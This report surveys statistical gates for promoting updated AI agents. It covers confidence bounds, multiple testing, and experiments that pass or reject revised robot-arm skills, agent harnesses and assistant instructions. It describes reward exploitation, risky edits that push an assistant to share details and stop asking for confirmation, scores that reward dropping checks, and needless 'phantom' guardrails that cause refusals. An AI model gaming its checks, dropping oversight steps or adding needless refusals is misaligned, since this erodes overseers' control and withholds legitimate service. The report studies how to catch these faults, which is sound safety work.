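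Safe completions need their own test. With 45 gains and 40 losses, the lower bound for B is about 10 fewer safe completions per 1,000 than the champion, so the shop would have to tolerate a loss of that size to promote B. For one challenger fixed in advance, the developer can run both tests at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. A challenger must pass both to be promoted, and one that is unacceptably worse on either measure passes the test for that measure at most 5% of the time.

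### When no false commits occur

The true rate of false commits can be above zero even when a test finds none. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no false commits in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, and it is close to 3 ÷ n. After 1,000 cases with no false commits, the limit is about 0.3%. The database guard described earlier had no unsafe executions in 216 episodes, so by this limit its true rate could be as high as 1.4%, even if those episodes were independent.

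To rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher, the developer needs about 30,000 cases without an error. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases. A grave error at that rate would occur about ten times in 100,000 monthly requests, but a test of 1,000 cases would contain no such error 90% of the time.

Comparing two versions on such harms is even harder. Suppose both make a grave error once in 10,000 requests, but on different requests. A test would need about 124,000 cases to have an 80% chance of ruling out that the challenger's rate is double the champion's. Few developers have that many scored cases for one update, so an ordinary replay set cannot support a claim that grave harms have not become more common.

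Testing dangerous situations separately can reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose a £6,000 loss can happen only through a fraud attempt, and 1% of requests are fraud attempts. After 300 fraud cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% of attempts, or 1 in 10,000 of all requests. This works only if the 300 cases resemble real attempts and the agent has no other way to cause such a loss. A payment cap enforced outside the agent protects against the loss even if neither condition holds.

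### High-confidence policy improvement

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned the promotion of a new policy into a procedure with a stated error rate. The user chooses a performance floor and an error probability δ. The probability that the procedure returns a policy below the floor is then at most δ. In outline, it has four steps:

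1. Divide the recorded data into two parts.
2. Use one part to find a candidate policy.
3. Use the held-out part to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise keep the old policy.

The held-out data are essential because a search picks candidates that did well on the first part, sometimes by luck. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple lower bound, the observed average minus √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n). With 1,000 held-out cases and δ at 5%, the subtracted amount is 3.9 percentage points. Challenger A's safe-completion rate of 86.0% becomes 82.1%, just above a floor set at the champion's 82%. B's 82.5% becomes 78.6%, so the shop would keep the champion rather than switch to B.

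The original setting is harder than replay because the developer cannot run the candidate and has only records of what the old policy did. The developer gives each record a weight, which is the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. If the candidate grants a certain refund with probability 0.6 and the old policy did so with probability 0.2, a record of that refund counts three times. Over five steps with the same ratio, the ratios multiply to a weight of 3⁵ = 243, so a few records can determine the result.

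For harm, the test runs in the opposite direction. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a method that releases a policy only if the upper confidence bound on its expected cost is below a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same test to language models trained on human preferences, and its method chooses candidates that are likely to pass.

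The choice of bound matters a lot for rare harms. Both methods use Student's t-test, which is exact only when the average follows a normal distribution. With no false commits in 1,000 cases, the sample has no variation, so the t-test's upper bound is zero, which is plainly wrong. Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.9%, which is valid but too loose to be useful. The exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives 0.3%.

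The choice of δ involves the same trade-off between caution and usefulness. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) tested a version that mixed the old and new policies in eleven proportions and returned the mixture with the highest lower bound. Setting δ = 1, which removes the confidence requirement, gave the best average performance but was strongly unsafe on small datasets, so a developer who judged promotion rules by average performance would have chosen this unsafe setting.

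*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the procedure repeatedly to a driving system, and each promoted policy becomes the baseline for the next candidate. It compares the candidate's lower bound with a point estimate of the current policy's performance. If that estimate is too low by chance, the test is too easy. A confidence bound on the case-by-case difference between the two policies avoids this problem.

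The guarantee applies to the testing procedure, not to each challenger that passes. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) points out that calling a policy safe describes a belief given the data, not the policy itself. Suppose a team submits 100 challengers, 80 of them below the floor. If the test passes 5% of those 80 and half of the 20 good ones, the team promotes 4 bad challengers and 10 good ones. Nearly 30% of its promotions are then mistakes, even though the test stayed within its 5% limit on passing bad challengers.

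### Protecting several objectives at once

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes algorithms that let the user define one or more undesirable behaviours and set a maximum probability for each. In tests on simulated insulin treatment for diabetes, a standard learning algorithm often proposed treatments that caused more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, even though its objective penalised such episodes. The algorithm with the explicit constraint never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data.

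Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, come closest to the dominance rule. They require that, with probability above 1 − δ,

performance(new) − performance(old) > −ζ on every objective

where ζ is a small tolerance. With safe completions as one objective, avoided false commits as the other and ζ near zero, this is safety dominance with a probability attached. Among the policies that qualify, the user's weights decide which is best. The weights can express a preference, but they cannot buy a loss on any objective.

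Satija and colleagues give two ways to meet the requirement. The first keeps the new policy close to the old one wherever the data contain few examples. The second extends high-confidence policy improvement to d objectives. It calculates a bound on held-out data for each objective, with an error allowance of δ ÷ d. With two objectives and δ at 5%, each bound has to hold with 97.5% confidence.

They compared both methods with a plain weighted score on 100 random grid worlds, in which an agent had to reach a goal quickly and avoid pits. With δ set to 10%, both methods failed less than 10% of the time. The weighted score often produced policies that were slower than the old one or fell into more pits. More data did not help, because a policy could still score higher overall while doing worse on one of the two measures.

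The same pattern appeared in hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that doctors rarely give. The doctors' own decisions scored 64.8 for survival and 13.6 for rare treatments, where lower is better. A policy trained only on survival scored 97.7 but doubled the rare-treatment score to 27.6. With the same preference for survival, the first protected method scored 66.1 for survival and 13.4 for rare treatments. These scores are estimates from past records, because nobody treated patients with the policies, and the large survival gain may partly reflect treatments for which there is little evidence in the records. When the two objectives had equal weight, even the plain weighted score met both constraints, but users cannot count on finding such weights.

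*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) separates a goal, which the developer wants to maximise, from guardrails, which must not fall by more than a set proportion. This proportion works like a non-inferiority margin. If the champion completes 82% of requests safely and the shop tolerates a relative loss of 1%, the floor is 81.2%. The probability that the chosen policy breaks any guardrail is at most α.

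Their method also needs no held-out data. It adds random noise while shortlisting candidates, so that no single record much affects the shortlist, and then calculates slightly wider confidence bounds on the whole dataset. If no candidate passes, the method returns the baseline. Cho and colleagues tested it on 2,949 policies for deciding which users should receive text messages. The guardrails required that user retention not fall and that costs rise by no more than 50%. The method found an acceptable policy up to 300% more often than the alternatives, with no recorded guardrail violations.

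These guarantees rest on demanding assumptions. Satija and colleagues assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a known policy that produced the data. Cho and colleagues assume independent records, a finite list of policies and known probabilities for each recorded action. Every action must also have had some minimum chance of being taken in every situation, because records can't show the effect of an action that was never tried.

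Some methods let a challenger only partly replace the champion. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin et al., 2026) trains a policy that abstains where near-optimal policies disagree and leaves those cases to an expert or a trusted baseline. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) limits how much more likely an action can become than under a safe policy. If the champion grants a certain refund 10% of the time and the limit is a factor of 2, a challenger that would grant it 60% of the time can grant it only about 20% of the time. The method uses the safe policy's records to find the loosest limit that keeps expected harm within the user's tolerance.

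### Many challengers and repeated looks

An error rate of 5% applies to one test of one challenger. If a team tests 20 unsafe challengers and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The 2015 paper on high-confidence policy improvement understated how such errors add up. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the limit on the chance of an error after k rounds from 2δ to kδ, with a maximum of 1. With δ at 5%, the limit reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

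The simplest correction divides the error allowance among the tests. For 20 challengers and a total of 5%, each test gets 0.25%. This only about doubles the number of clean cases needed to exclude a false-commit rate of 1 in 1,000, from 3,000 for a single test to 6,000. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) uses a weaker correction that limits the expected share of unsafe policies among those that pass. This is useful when a developer wants several good candidates, but it can let an unsafe one through more often.

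Dividing the allowance works if the team lists its challengers before seeing any results. If the team reads the failures and writes the next prompt to fix them, the new challenger has in effect been trained on the test set, and its score may be too high. Using fresh cases for the final test removes this problem.

Early stopping inflates errors in a similar way. A team that checks results daily and promotes the challenger at the first p-value below 5% risks a false positive at every check. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, measured this effect on automated research agents that propose trading rules. They simulated 3,000 market histories in which none of 24 rules had a real advantage. Repeated testing at the 5% level promoted at least one rule in 94.5% of the histories.

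An anytime-valid test stays valid however often anyone looks at the results. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the challenger is no safer than the champion. To apply it to false commits, the shop starts with one unit of evidence and stakes a fixed fraction of it, say 20%, on every case. A fix multiplies the evidence by 1.2, a regression multiplies it by 0.8, and an unchanged case leaves it as it was. If the claim is true, the evidence cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5% (1 ÷ 20).

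B's 7 fixes and 4 regressions give 1.2⁷ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.5, far below the threshold of 20. At this stake, a challenger would need 17 fixes in a row to reach the threshold, whereas 5 in a row would satisfy the exact test with a sample size fixed in advance. With a larger stake, a strong challenger would reach the threshold sooner, but each regression would reduce the product more.

To cover many challengers, Benhamou and colleagues give the programme one error budget for its lifetime. A challenger that receives a share π of a 5% budget needs evidence of at least 1 ÷ (0.05 × π). If each new challenger gets a quarter of the remaining budget, the first needs evidence of 80 and the tenth about 1,065. At a 20% stake, reaching those thresholds takes 25 and 39 fixes in a row. Each challenger must be registered before its first test case, a changed challenger counts as a new one, and abandoning a challenger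 does not return its share to the budget.

With this rule, none of the 3,000 histories produced a false promotion, and the paper's method puts the upper limit on the false promotion rate at 0.128%. In another simulation, an agent chose which candidates to test by looking at their past results, which were all pure chance. Repeated testing led to a false promotion in 93.07% of runs. Anytime-valid tests without a shared budget reduced this to 18.40%, and adding the shared budget reduced it to 1.77%.

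The budgeted test is slower than the naive one. It detected a moderate real advantage in 70.1% of simulated histories, typically after 2,327 trading days. The naive test typically took 125 days, but its alarms were weak evidence of a real advantage. For a refund agent, waiting as long as the budgeted test requires could keep a worse version in service, so a shop with few changed cases may prefer one fixed-size test on fresh data.

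An old promotion is also weak evidence about the present. The bets accumulate, so their total can stay high after an advantage has disappeared. Benhamou and colleagues let the authorisation expire and treat each renewal as a new test, with new data and its own share of the budget.

### Small losses over many promotions

Tolerated losses add up even if every non-inferiority test gives the right answer. If each promotion is allowed to lose 0.1 percentage points, the total loss can reach 2 points after 20 promotions.

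Medical regulators call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated repeated updates to medical software. Performance regularly drifted downwards under simple approval rules that didn't control errors. Two rules that controlled errors across the whole sequence of updates limited the drift and still approved most useful updates.

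*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such online testing methods control the error rate only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution over the whole period. A new kind of receipt fraud halfway through the year would break this condition.

Lonkar's remedy is to compare each challenger with a frozen reference, which limits the total loss over any number of promotions, apart from the chance of error in each test. The reference has to run on the same current cases as the challenger, because its old score may come from easier requests. This comparison can also require more cases, since versions many updates apart usually disagree more often.

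The comparison with the champion is still necessary. Suppose the reference made 12 false commits per 1,000, later updates reduced the champion's rate to 6, and a challenger makes 11. The challenger passes against the reference, but deploying it would undo most of the improvement.

### InvEvolve's two gates

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InvEvolve*, combine both comparisons and add an allowance for the difference between replay and deployment. In their system, a language model writes rules for ordering stock. Each rule runs on recorded demand, and its gain over another rule is the reduction in cost on the same demand history. A new rule becomes champion if it meets two conditions:

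lower bound on gain over the reference ≥ ξ

lower bound on gain over the champion ≥ ε + ξ

Here ε is the smallest improvement worth having, and ξ is the most that the average gain in deployment may differ from the average gain in replay, for any comparison the gate makes.

If the confidence bounds hold, the new rule's true average gain in replay is at least ξ over the reference and at least ε + ξ over the champion. Deployment can reduce each gain by at most ξ, so in service the new rule is no worse than the reference and better than the champion by at least ε. A non-inferiority test can make the same allowance for the replay gap. If the margin is 5 false commits per 1,000 and the gap is at most 1 per 1,000, the upper confidence bound on the worsening in replay must stay below 4 per 1,000.

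In each period, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, but the chance that at least one fails can grow with each period. With δ at 5%, that chance could be as high as 60% over twelve monthly rounds, so a developer who wants to limit it to 5% for the year has to set δ near 0.4% per round. The model also receives earlier replay results before it writes the next rule. Huang and colleagues assume that the confidence bounds remain valid despite this feedback, and note that independent simulations for each evaluation can ensure this. The assumption is harder to defend when the same recordings are reused.

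At the end of each period, the system deploys the rule with the highest upper bound on its gain among all those certified against the reference. This may not be the champion that passed both gates, so the guarantee for the deployed rule covers only the comparison with the reference. An organization that wants the guarantees from both gates would have to deploy the certified champion instead.

Huang and colleagues tested the system on 30 simulated stock problems. In 25 of them, the rules it chose from 100 days of data beat the best of five standard rules over the next 30 days. The same language model without the special training did so in 13. The tests adjusted ξ and the confidence bounds for practical use, so they show the system is useful but do not confirm the theorem.

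The standard form of their confidence bound would also be too loose for false commits. With one reference, one champion, one challenger and 1,000 cases, it subtracts almost 10 percentage points from the observed gain. The shop would need more than 9 million cases to reduce the subtraction to 0.1 points. A refund gate could keep the two conditions but would need bounds designed for rare yes-or-no outcomes.

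### Which assumptions fail for language-model agents

The exact paired test and the zero-event bound require cases that are independent, drawn from the requests the agent will face, and scored correctly. These conditions are hard to meet. If 1,000 recordings are ten near-identical versions of each of 100 situations, they may provide little more information than 100 cases, and the zero-event bound would then be about 3% instead of 0.3%. Shared weights and prompts make the dependence between cases worse in service, because one weakness can produce the same wrong refund for every customer who finds the wording that triggers it.

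Scoring errors also weaken the guarantee. If reviewers miss half of all false commits and find none in 1,000 cases, the upper limit on the false-commit rate is 0.6%. If they miss more of the challenger's errors than the champion's, perhaps because the challenger's explanations are more persuasive, the comparison is biased in the challenger's favor. A larger test set narrows the confidence interval but does not remove this bias.

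Methods that reweight old records work poorly for these agents. Prinster and colleagues' method requires the probability of each action under both policies. A developer who uses a model through another company's service may be unable to obtain these probabilities. A challenger with a new tool can also take actions that the champion never took, and reweighting the champion's records cannot show the results of those actions. Running the challenger on the replay set avoids the need for weights but requires stand-ins for the customer and the payment system.

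Cho and colleagues assume that a system's earlier actions don't affect the situations it meets later. That assumption fails for a refund agent, because its replies shape what customers write next. Replay is easier for stock ordering, because the developer can run a new rule on the recorded demand. In a refund conversation, the challenger may ask a question that the old system didn't, and the record won't contain the customer's answer. Grouping situations into a finite list, as the sepsis study did with 750 patient states, would also put an honest customer and someone skilled at imitating one in the same group.

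A guarantee applies only to the version the developer tested. Benhamou and colleagues store a digital fingerprint of each rule and its settings, so any change is visible. A shop can do this for its prompt and tools but may not notice if a supplier changes the model without changing its name.

Statistical control also covers only harms that someone has defined, a limit stated in the 2017 work on well-behaved machines. An update could make the refund agent reveal one customer's address to another while still processing refunds correctly. If the shop's scoring had no rule against this, neither S nor F would change, however many cases the developer ran.

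## Experiments that compare promotion rules

Experiments can show how a promotion rule performs even when its statistical guarantees do not hold. The five main experiments discussed here date from 2026 and ran in simulated or closed test environments, where mistakes could not affect customers or patients.

### Direct replacement and gated upgrades on a robot arm

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded the skills of a simulated robot arm. The arm could grasp, align and place objects, and each skill was a separate, replaceable module. One system kept its original skills, another installed every new version immediately, and a third sent each new version through a gate.

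The gate began with four checks. The interface check tested whether the rest of the system could still call the skill, and the policy check tested whether the existing safety rules covered everything the new version could do. The behaviour check compared the old and new versions on success, timing, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries. The recovery check tested whether the system could still stop the new version or return to the old one after a failure. A version that passed these checks went through isolated tests and a shadow run before activation. The system then kept monitoring it and could roll it back.

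Qin and colleagues explain the need for a recovery check with a hypothetical grasping skill that uses 40% more force and skips an alignment step. Every movement stays within the force limit, so the skill passes a check on individual actions. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment step, so the system can no longer recover properly if a grasp fails.

The experiment had six rounds of upgrades and 15 runs with different random seeds. These are the averages for the last round.

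| Outcome | Original skills kept | Every new version installed | Gated upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Episodes with a rule violation or near-violation | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

If completed tasks stand in for safe completions and rule violations for false commits, the gated system passes the dominance rule against the original skills, but the directly upgraded system fails it. These substitutes are approximate, because a system can complete a task while breaking a rule, and the violation rate includes near misses.

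In Qin and colleagues' table, gated upgrades raised task success by 1.9 percentage points over the original skills, about a quarter of the 7.4-point gain from direct replacement. The paper nevertheless concludes that gated upgrades preserve most of the benefit of upgrading. The results are too noisy to settle the matter. The 95% confidence interval for the gated system's success relative to direct replacement runs from 11.2 points lower to 0.6 points higher, and the researchers estimate that they would need 25 to 30 runs to reliably detect a gap of the observed size.

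The 60% figure has a standard deviation of 49 points across runs, which is what 9 runs at 100% and 6 runs at 0% would produce. It therefore seems to be the share of the 15 runs that had an unsafe version in the last round. In a smaller set of five runs, the figure was 40%, or two runs.

### How the test defined an unsafe upgrade

An activation counted as unsafe if the installed version caused unsafe behaviour. The researchers built the faulty versions themselves and acknowledge that they designed each one to violate at least one of the gate's four checks. The experiment therefore shows that the gate stops the kinds of fault it was designed to stop.

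For each skill, the researchers prepared 6 good versions and 8 faulty ones. Because 57% of the versions were faulty, a system that installs every version could be expected to run an unsafe one more than half the time. Direct replacement would presumably have looked much safer if only one version in ten had been faulty.

Most versions with planted faults were also easy to tell apart from good ones. Good versions scored 1.00 on the interface check, and versions with a broken interface scored 0.50. The four checks stopped 18 of the 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. The other 6 faulty versions scored near the acceptance threshold, and later stages stopped them. In the one run with published scores for every version, no version failed the recovery check, so the screening results provide little evidence about that check's value.

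All four checks may miss faults that arise in real training, such as a skill that learns to exploit its reward by pushing an object into the target area without grasping it. Qin and colleagues describe testing the checks on such faults as an important next step. Until someone does, the zero in the table applies only to faults like the planted ones. Even for those, 15 runs without an unsafe activation are consistent with a true rate as high as about 18% of runs.

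A stricter gate may also reject many good updates. In another test with three levels of strictness, the gate stopped every faulty version, but the paper reports a "false accept rate" of 54% to 64%. That label can't be right if no faulty version was accepted. According to the accompanying text, the figure comes from rejected candidates, including good ones, so the gate probably rejected more than half of the good versions.

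### Shadow runs and rollbacks in the robot experiment

Of the regressions that Qin and colleagues detected before activation, isolated tests caught 60% and shadow runs caught the other 40%. Excessive retries appeared only in shadow runs, about 8 times per run, because they depended on the timing of the live input. Each shadow run also found about 17 conflicts with the safety rules that the isolated tests had missed.

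The 40% is a share of the regressions found, so it does not measure how many regressions both stages missed. The "live" input also came from a simulator. Qin and colleagues estimate that the unsafe activation rate would rise from 0% to 6.2% without the shadow stage, but they calculated this mainly from the logs of the full system.

To test rollback, the researchers activated upgrades and then disturbed the robot arm with sensor noise, delayed movements, unfamiliar object positions or all three. Rollback restored safe operation in 79.6% of attempts according to the paper's detailed results, and 79.8% according to its summary. There were 48 attempts in each of five runs, so about 49 of 240 failed.

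Rollback is easier in a simulator than on a factory floor because a simulator can reset the arm's state instantly, whereas a real arm may be holding an object and has to reach a safe position first. Real motors also add delays and wear that could change a skill's behaviour after it has passed every check. The researchers have not yet tried the gate on a physical robot.

### Accepting every revision or only the winners

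*Scale and Selection* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares two promotion rules in the same improvement loop. The agent is a language model that controls a simulated robot arm by looking at screenshots and positioning a virtual gripper. The model stays fixed. In each round, a second model reads records of the agent's attempts and proposes one change to the agent's harness, meaning its prompts, tools and control rules.

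Under one rule, every revision became the starting point for the next. Training success rose for a few rounds and then fell. With 100 cases per round, it rose from 42% to 47%, fell to 34%, and was 38% after ten rounds. It fell from 40% to 15% with 20 cases per round, from 30% to 10% with 10 cases, and from 40% to zero with 5 cases.

Under the other rule, the loop promoted a revision only if it completed more tasks than the current harness on the same cases. After 30 rounds, Wei and colleagues tested the final champions on 100 cases from ten tasks that had not been used for selection. The original harness completed 51% of these cases.

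| Cases used for selection | Success on those cases, start to finish | Promotions in 30 rounds | Success on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% to 40% | 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 30% to 70% | 3 | 54% |
| 20 | 40% to 55% | 2 | 51% |
| 100 | 41% to 60% | 8 | 67% |

The champion selected on ten cases gained the most in training (40 percentage points) but scored 3 points higher than the original harness on held-out cases. The champion selected on five cases doubled its training score but scored 4 points lower than the original on the held-out cases. Differences of 3 or 4 points on 100 cases could easily be due to chance, so none of the three smaller selection sets produced a clear change on new tasks.

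With 100 selection cases, held-out success rose by 16 points, or about 2.3 standard errors if the held-out cases are independent. The true standard error may be larger, because ten cases came from each task and one improvement could help all ten.

A worse challenger is also more likely to be promoted by luck when the selection set is small. If the champion completes 40% of tasks and a challenger completes 30%, the challenger would score higher than the champion about 25% of the time on five independent cases, but about 6% of the time on 100.

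Better decisions may not be the only reason for the improvement. The model that writes the revisions also read 100 records per round instead of 5, which gave it more failures to learn from. Wei and colleagues changed the number of records used for reading and for selection together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require a loop that reads 100 records but selects on 5, or the reverse. They also ran only one campaign for each size, and the largest needed 20 times as many attempts per round as the smallest.

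The comparison between the two rules is weaker evidence than the held-out result. At 100 cases, the fall from 42% to 38% is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 7 points. The falls at the smaller sizes are steeper but involve very few cases, such as a drop from 8 successes to 3 out of 20. All four runs ended lower than they began, which supports the researchers' conclusion. However, the researchers stopped these runs once the downward trend was clear and report no held-out scores for them, so the experiment does not show how much worse the accept-everything harnesses would have been on new tasks.

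Individual promotion decisions were also unreliable. When Wei and colleagues tested 20 revised harnesses on the held-out cases, the promoted ones averaged 54.0% and the rejected ones 50.9%. All of these figures measure task success, and the experiment did not measure harm.

### Acceptance rules and safety dominance

*CoTrace* (2026), a method for improving agents that work through a computer's command line, counts changes in individual tasks. If a challenger newly solves w tasks and newly breaks ℓ, the method promotes it when

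w > ℓ

Because w − ℓ is the change in the number of solved tasks, on the same cases this rule is the same as the one Wei and colleagues used, except that CoTrace accepts some ties.

In the CoTrace experiment, updates to the model and its harness raised the number of solved tasks from 78 to 88 out of 102. A variant trained by trial and error reached 90. Repeated runs of the same system differed by about two tasks, so a net gain of one task is weak evidence for any single promotion. The experiment used the same 102 tasks to decide promotions and to compute the final totals, so those totals may be somewhat too high.

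Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, add a limit on broken cases. Their method improves agents that work with electronic health records by editing a small library of written instructions. It tests each edit on up to 18 cases that the agent failed earlier and 18 that it passed. F₀ is the number of earlier failures that the current library passes when it runs again, and R₀ is the number of earlier successes that it now fails. F and R are the same counts for the edited library. The method accepts an edit only if

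(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

Suppose the current library now passes 3 of the earlier failures and fails 2 of the earlier successes. An edit that passes 7 and fails 2 has a net gain of 4 and qualifies. An edit that passes 12 and fails 3 has a net gain of 8, but the method rejects it because it fails more of the earlier successes than the current library does. Subtracting the current library's counts, F₀ and R₀, keeps an edit from getting credit for recoveries that happen by chance.

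The limit on broken cases matters because half of the test cases are earlier failures, and most services fail much less often than that. Suppose an edit fixes 4 of 18 failures and breaks 2 of 18 successes, while rerunning the current library changes no outcomes. The net gain in the test is 2. If the same proportions held for the shop's champion, with its 820 safe completions and 180 other outcomes, the edit would gain 40 completions and lose 91. The edit meets the first condition but fails the second.

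The limit applies to the number of broken cases, so an edit can repair two and break two others. It also covers only cases like those in the test. Across five runs with the open model gpt-oss-120b, GRASP raised average success on a clinical benchmark from 40.6% to 88.8%, while the best of five competing methods reached 67.8%. Moll and colleagues report that writing instructions without validating them was no better than having none. But on unfamiliar kinds of task in a second benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 67.0% with GRASP's instructions and 83.6% without them. Results varied widely between runs, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

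As published, none of these rules satisfies safety dominance, because none counts false commits separately. Suppose an agent hands all 18 of the earlier failures to a doctor. An edited version completes 5 of them correctly, places a wrong medication order in 4, and hands over the remaining 9. It still succeeds wherever the original did. All three rules would promote the edited version, although it makes four more false commits.

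The rules would be enough for an agent that never defers, because any rise in safe completions would mean an equal fall in false commits. If an agent can defer, its developer has to count harm separately.

*Safe Personal RSI* (Kicker Research Team, 2026), a report from the developers of a personal health assistant, comes closest to doing so. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, here limited to changes in the assistant's instructions. The procedure runs the current and proposed instructions on the same cases. It also looks for faults that both versions share, since these would not show up as a difference between them. The test accounts are synthetic, and the assistant can write drafts but not send them.

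The procedure groups violations into categories such as unauthorised disclosure and unauthorised commitments. It adopts an update only if all of these conditions hold:

- Each version has completed at least five runs.
- The update's highest risk in any category is at most 0.1 and no higher than the parent's highest.
- Its utility score does not fall, or it meets an alternative test that combines lower cost with a tolerated loss of success.
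- It has no confirmed failure on a case that the developers labelled as unauthorised disclosure, even if they have since repaired it.

The second condition can hide an increase in harm. Suppose the parent makes improper disclosures in 8% of cases and unauthorised commitments in 2%, while the update's rates are 8% and 7%. The highest risk is 8% for both systems, so the update passes. The report acknowledges this possibility. Comparing each category separately would reveal the increase.

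The utility score can also allow safe completions to fall. A successful run earns 1 point, and the score deducts up to 0.1 for cost, up to 0.1 for delay and 0.05 if the assistant asks for confirmation. If an assistant that always asked for confirmation stopped asking, its success rate could fall by five percentage points without lowering its score. The refund agent would gain points for no longer checking with a manager.

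| Rule | Separate measure of harm | What safety dominance would still require |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved (Wei and colleagues, *CoTrace*) | None | Count only safe completions as solved, and reject any rise in false commits |
| Net gain with a limit on broken cases (Moll and colleagues) | None | Count only safe completions as passes, and limit false commits across all cases |
| Parent-against-candidate test (*Safe Personal RSI*) | Highest risk in any category | Limit total false commits, and compare safe completions without deductions |

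### What the strictest gate admitted and rejected

Kicker tested its procedure with two deliberately risky edits. One encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers and report briefly. The other pushed it to empty the inbox, share requested details and stop asking questions. Across three models, the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for risk and 8 for utility.

The rejections prevented clear harm on one model, Qwen3-14B. Its original instructions led to violations in 21 of 140 attack runs, while the two edits, when adopted directly, led to 39 and 55. Rejecting the edits left the original instructions in place. Because their violation rate was still 15%, an absolute ceiling on violations is also needed.

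Many of the other rejections provide little evidence about safety. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the edits caused at most one violation in 140 attack runs, and seven of the eight rejections were for utility. In four supplementary trials with fewer cases and simpler scoring, the procedure eventually admitted the update every time. The decisions depended on utility differences close to zero.

The one update that the procedure admitted in the main study did slightly worse than its parent in the final evaluation. It had 1 violation in 140 attack runs, while its parent had none, and its utility was 0.938 instead of 0.948. With these results, it would fail the dominance rule. The single violation may be due to chance, but the result shows how a gate based on a few runs can pass a version that would fail a larger test.

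The report also covers repair, which defenders of a strict rule rely on when a useful challenger fails. In the main study, the researchers added prewritten safety clauses to failed updates, but none of the 20 attempts passed the follow-up test. In a separate study, a language model rewrote a risky update for GPT-5.6 Luna. Violations fell from 9 in 84 attack runs to none, and safe completions rose from 78 to 87 out of 87 runs. A general rule about authority, written by hand, achieved the same counts. This shows that repair can work, but this case did not need an automatic method.

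Another repair transferred only partly to a different model. The researchers produced and approved it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then used it on Qwen3-14B under stronger attacks. Compared with the risky update, the repaired instructions reduced violations from 58 to 15 in 84 attack runs and raised safe completions from 17 to 56 in 87 runs. They still led to a violation in 18% of attack runs, so a developer who reuses an approved repair on another model needs to put it through the gate again.

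### How a gate can choose the wrong version

A gate can compare two versions on identical cases and still be unfair if the developer built them under unequal conditions. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, the source of the intrusion-detector gate described earlier, addresses this problem. Suppose a team is testing a new prompt against a new model, and an engineer spends two weeks tuning the prompt but leaves the model on its default settings. If the prompt wins, the team knows which version is better today, but not which approach deserves further work.

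CoTrace shows how much a challenger's training data can matter. It trained some challengers on successful attempts from many harnesses, using 149 to 308 attempts per round, and the gate rejected all of them. Other challengers trained on only 30 to 50 attempts, all made with the harness they would later use. The accepted updates from this second group added six solved tasks. Someone who saw only the first group might have concluded that more training was useless.

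Like the lending challengers that FICO describes, each challenger in CoTrace differs from the champion in one respect, either the model or the harness. A kitchen experiment by Wei and colleagues shows why changing one at a time is useful. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 of 100 tasks with the original harness and 37 with the revised one. The newer GPT-6 Astra completed 37 with the original harness and 83 with the revised one. A developer who replaced the model and the harness together would see an increase from 2 to 83 and could not tell how much each change contributed.

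The measure used for promotion can also be wrong. In a chess project, a gate based on training loss promoted a version about 270 Elo points weaker. Training loss measures how far a model's outputs are from its training examples, while Elo reflects results in games. By the Elo formula, a player 270 points weaker than its opponent scores about 17 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. Playing the two versions against each other would have tested their playing strength. For a refund agent, the equivalent is to run both versions on complete requests instead of comparing how closely their replies resemble those of human staff.

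Gates can also accept safeguards that serve no purpose. *Phantom Guardrails* describes safeguards accepted for failures that never happened. Such a safeguard may look harmless in a test because nothing gets worse, but it lengthens the instructions and may cause needless refusals. Requiring each new safeguard to prevent a failure on a repeated run would filter out many of these.

The Kicker procedure has two weaknesses that could produce similar guards. It normally repeats a failed case to confirm the failure, but if the test budget runs out, it can count a single failed run as confirmed. It also chooses prewritten clauses by the case's label, so in one marketplace case labelled as a privacy risk, it selects a privacy clause even when the assistant's mistake was an unauthorised commitment. Repeated repairs can then add the same clause several times.

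### Why a gated score rises steadily

A chart of a gated system's progress often shows a line that never falls. Researchers who studied stagnating agent loops point out that this is partly because the gate discards every challenger with a lower score, so the chart leaves those scores out. Wei and colleagues likewise describe their champion's training score as "non-decreasing by construction".

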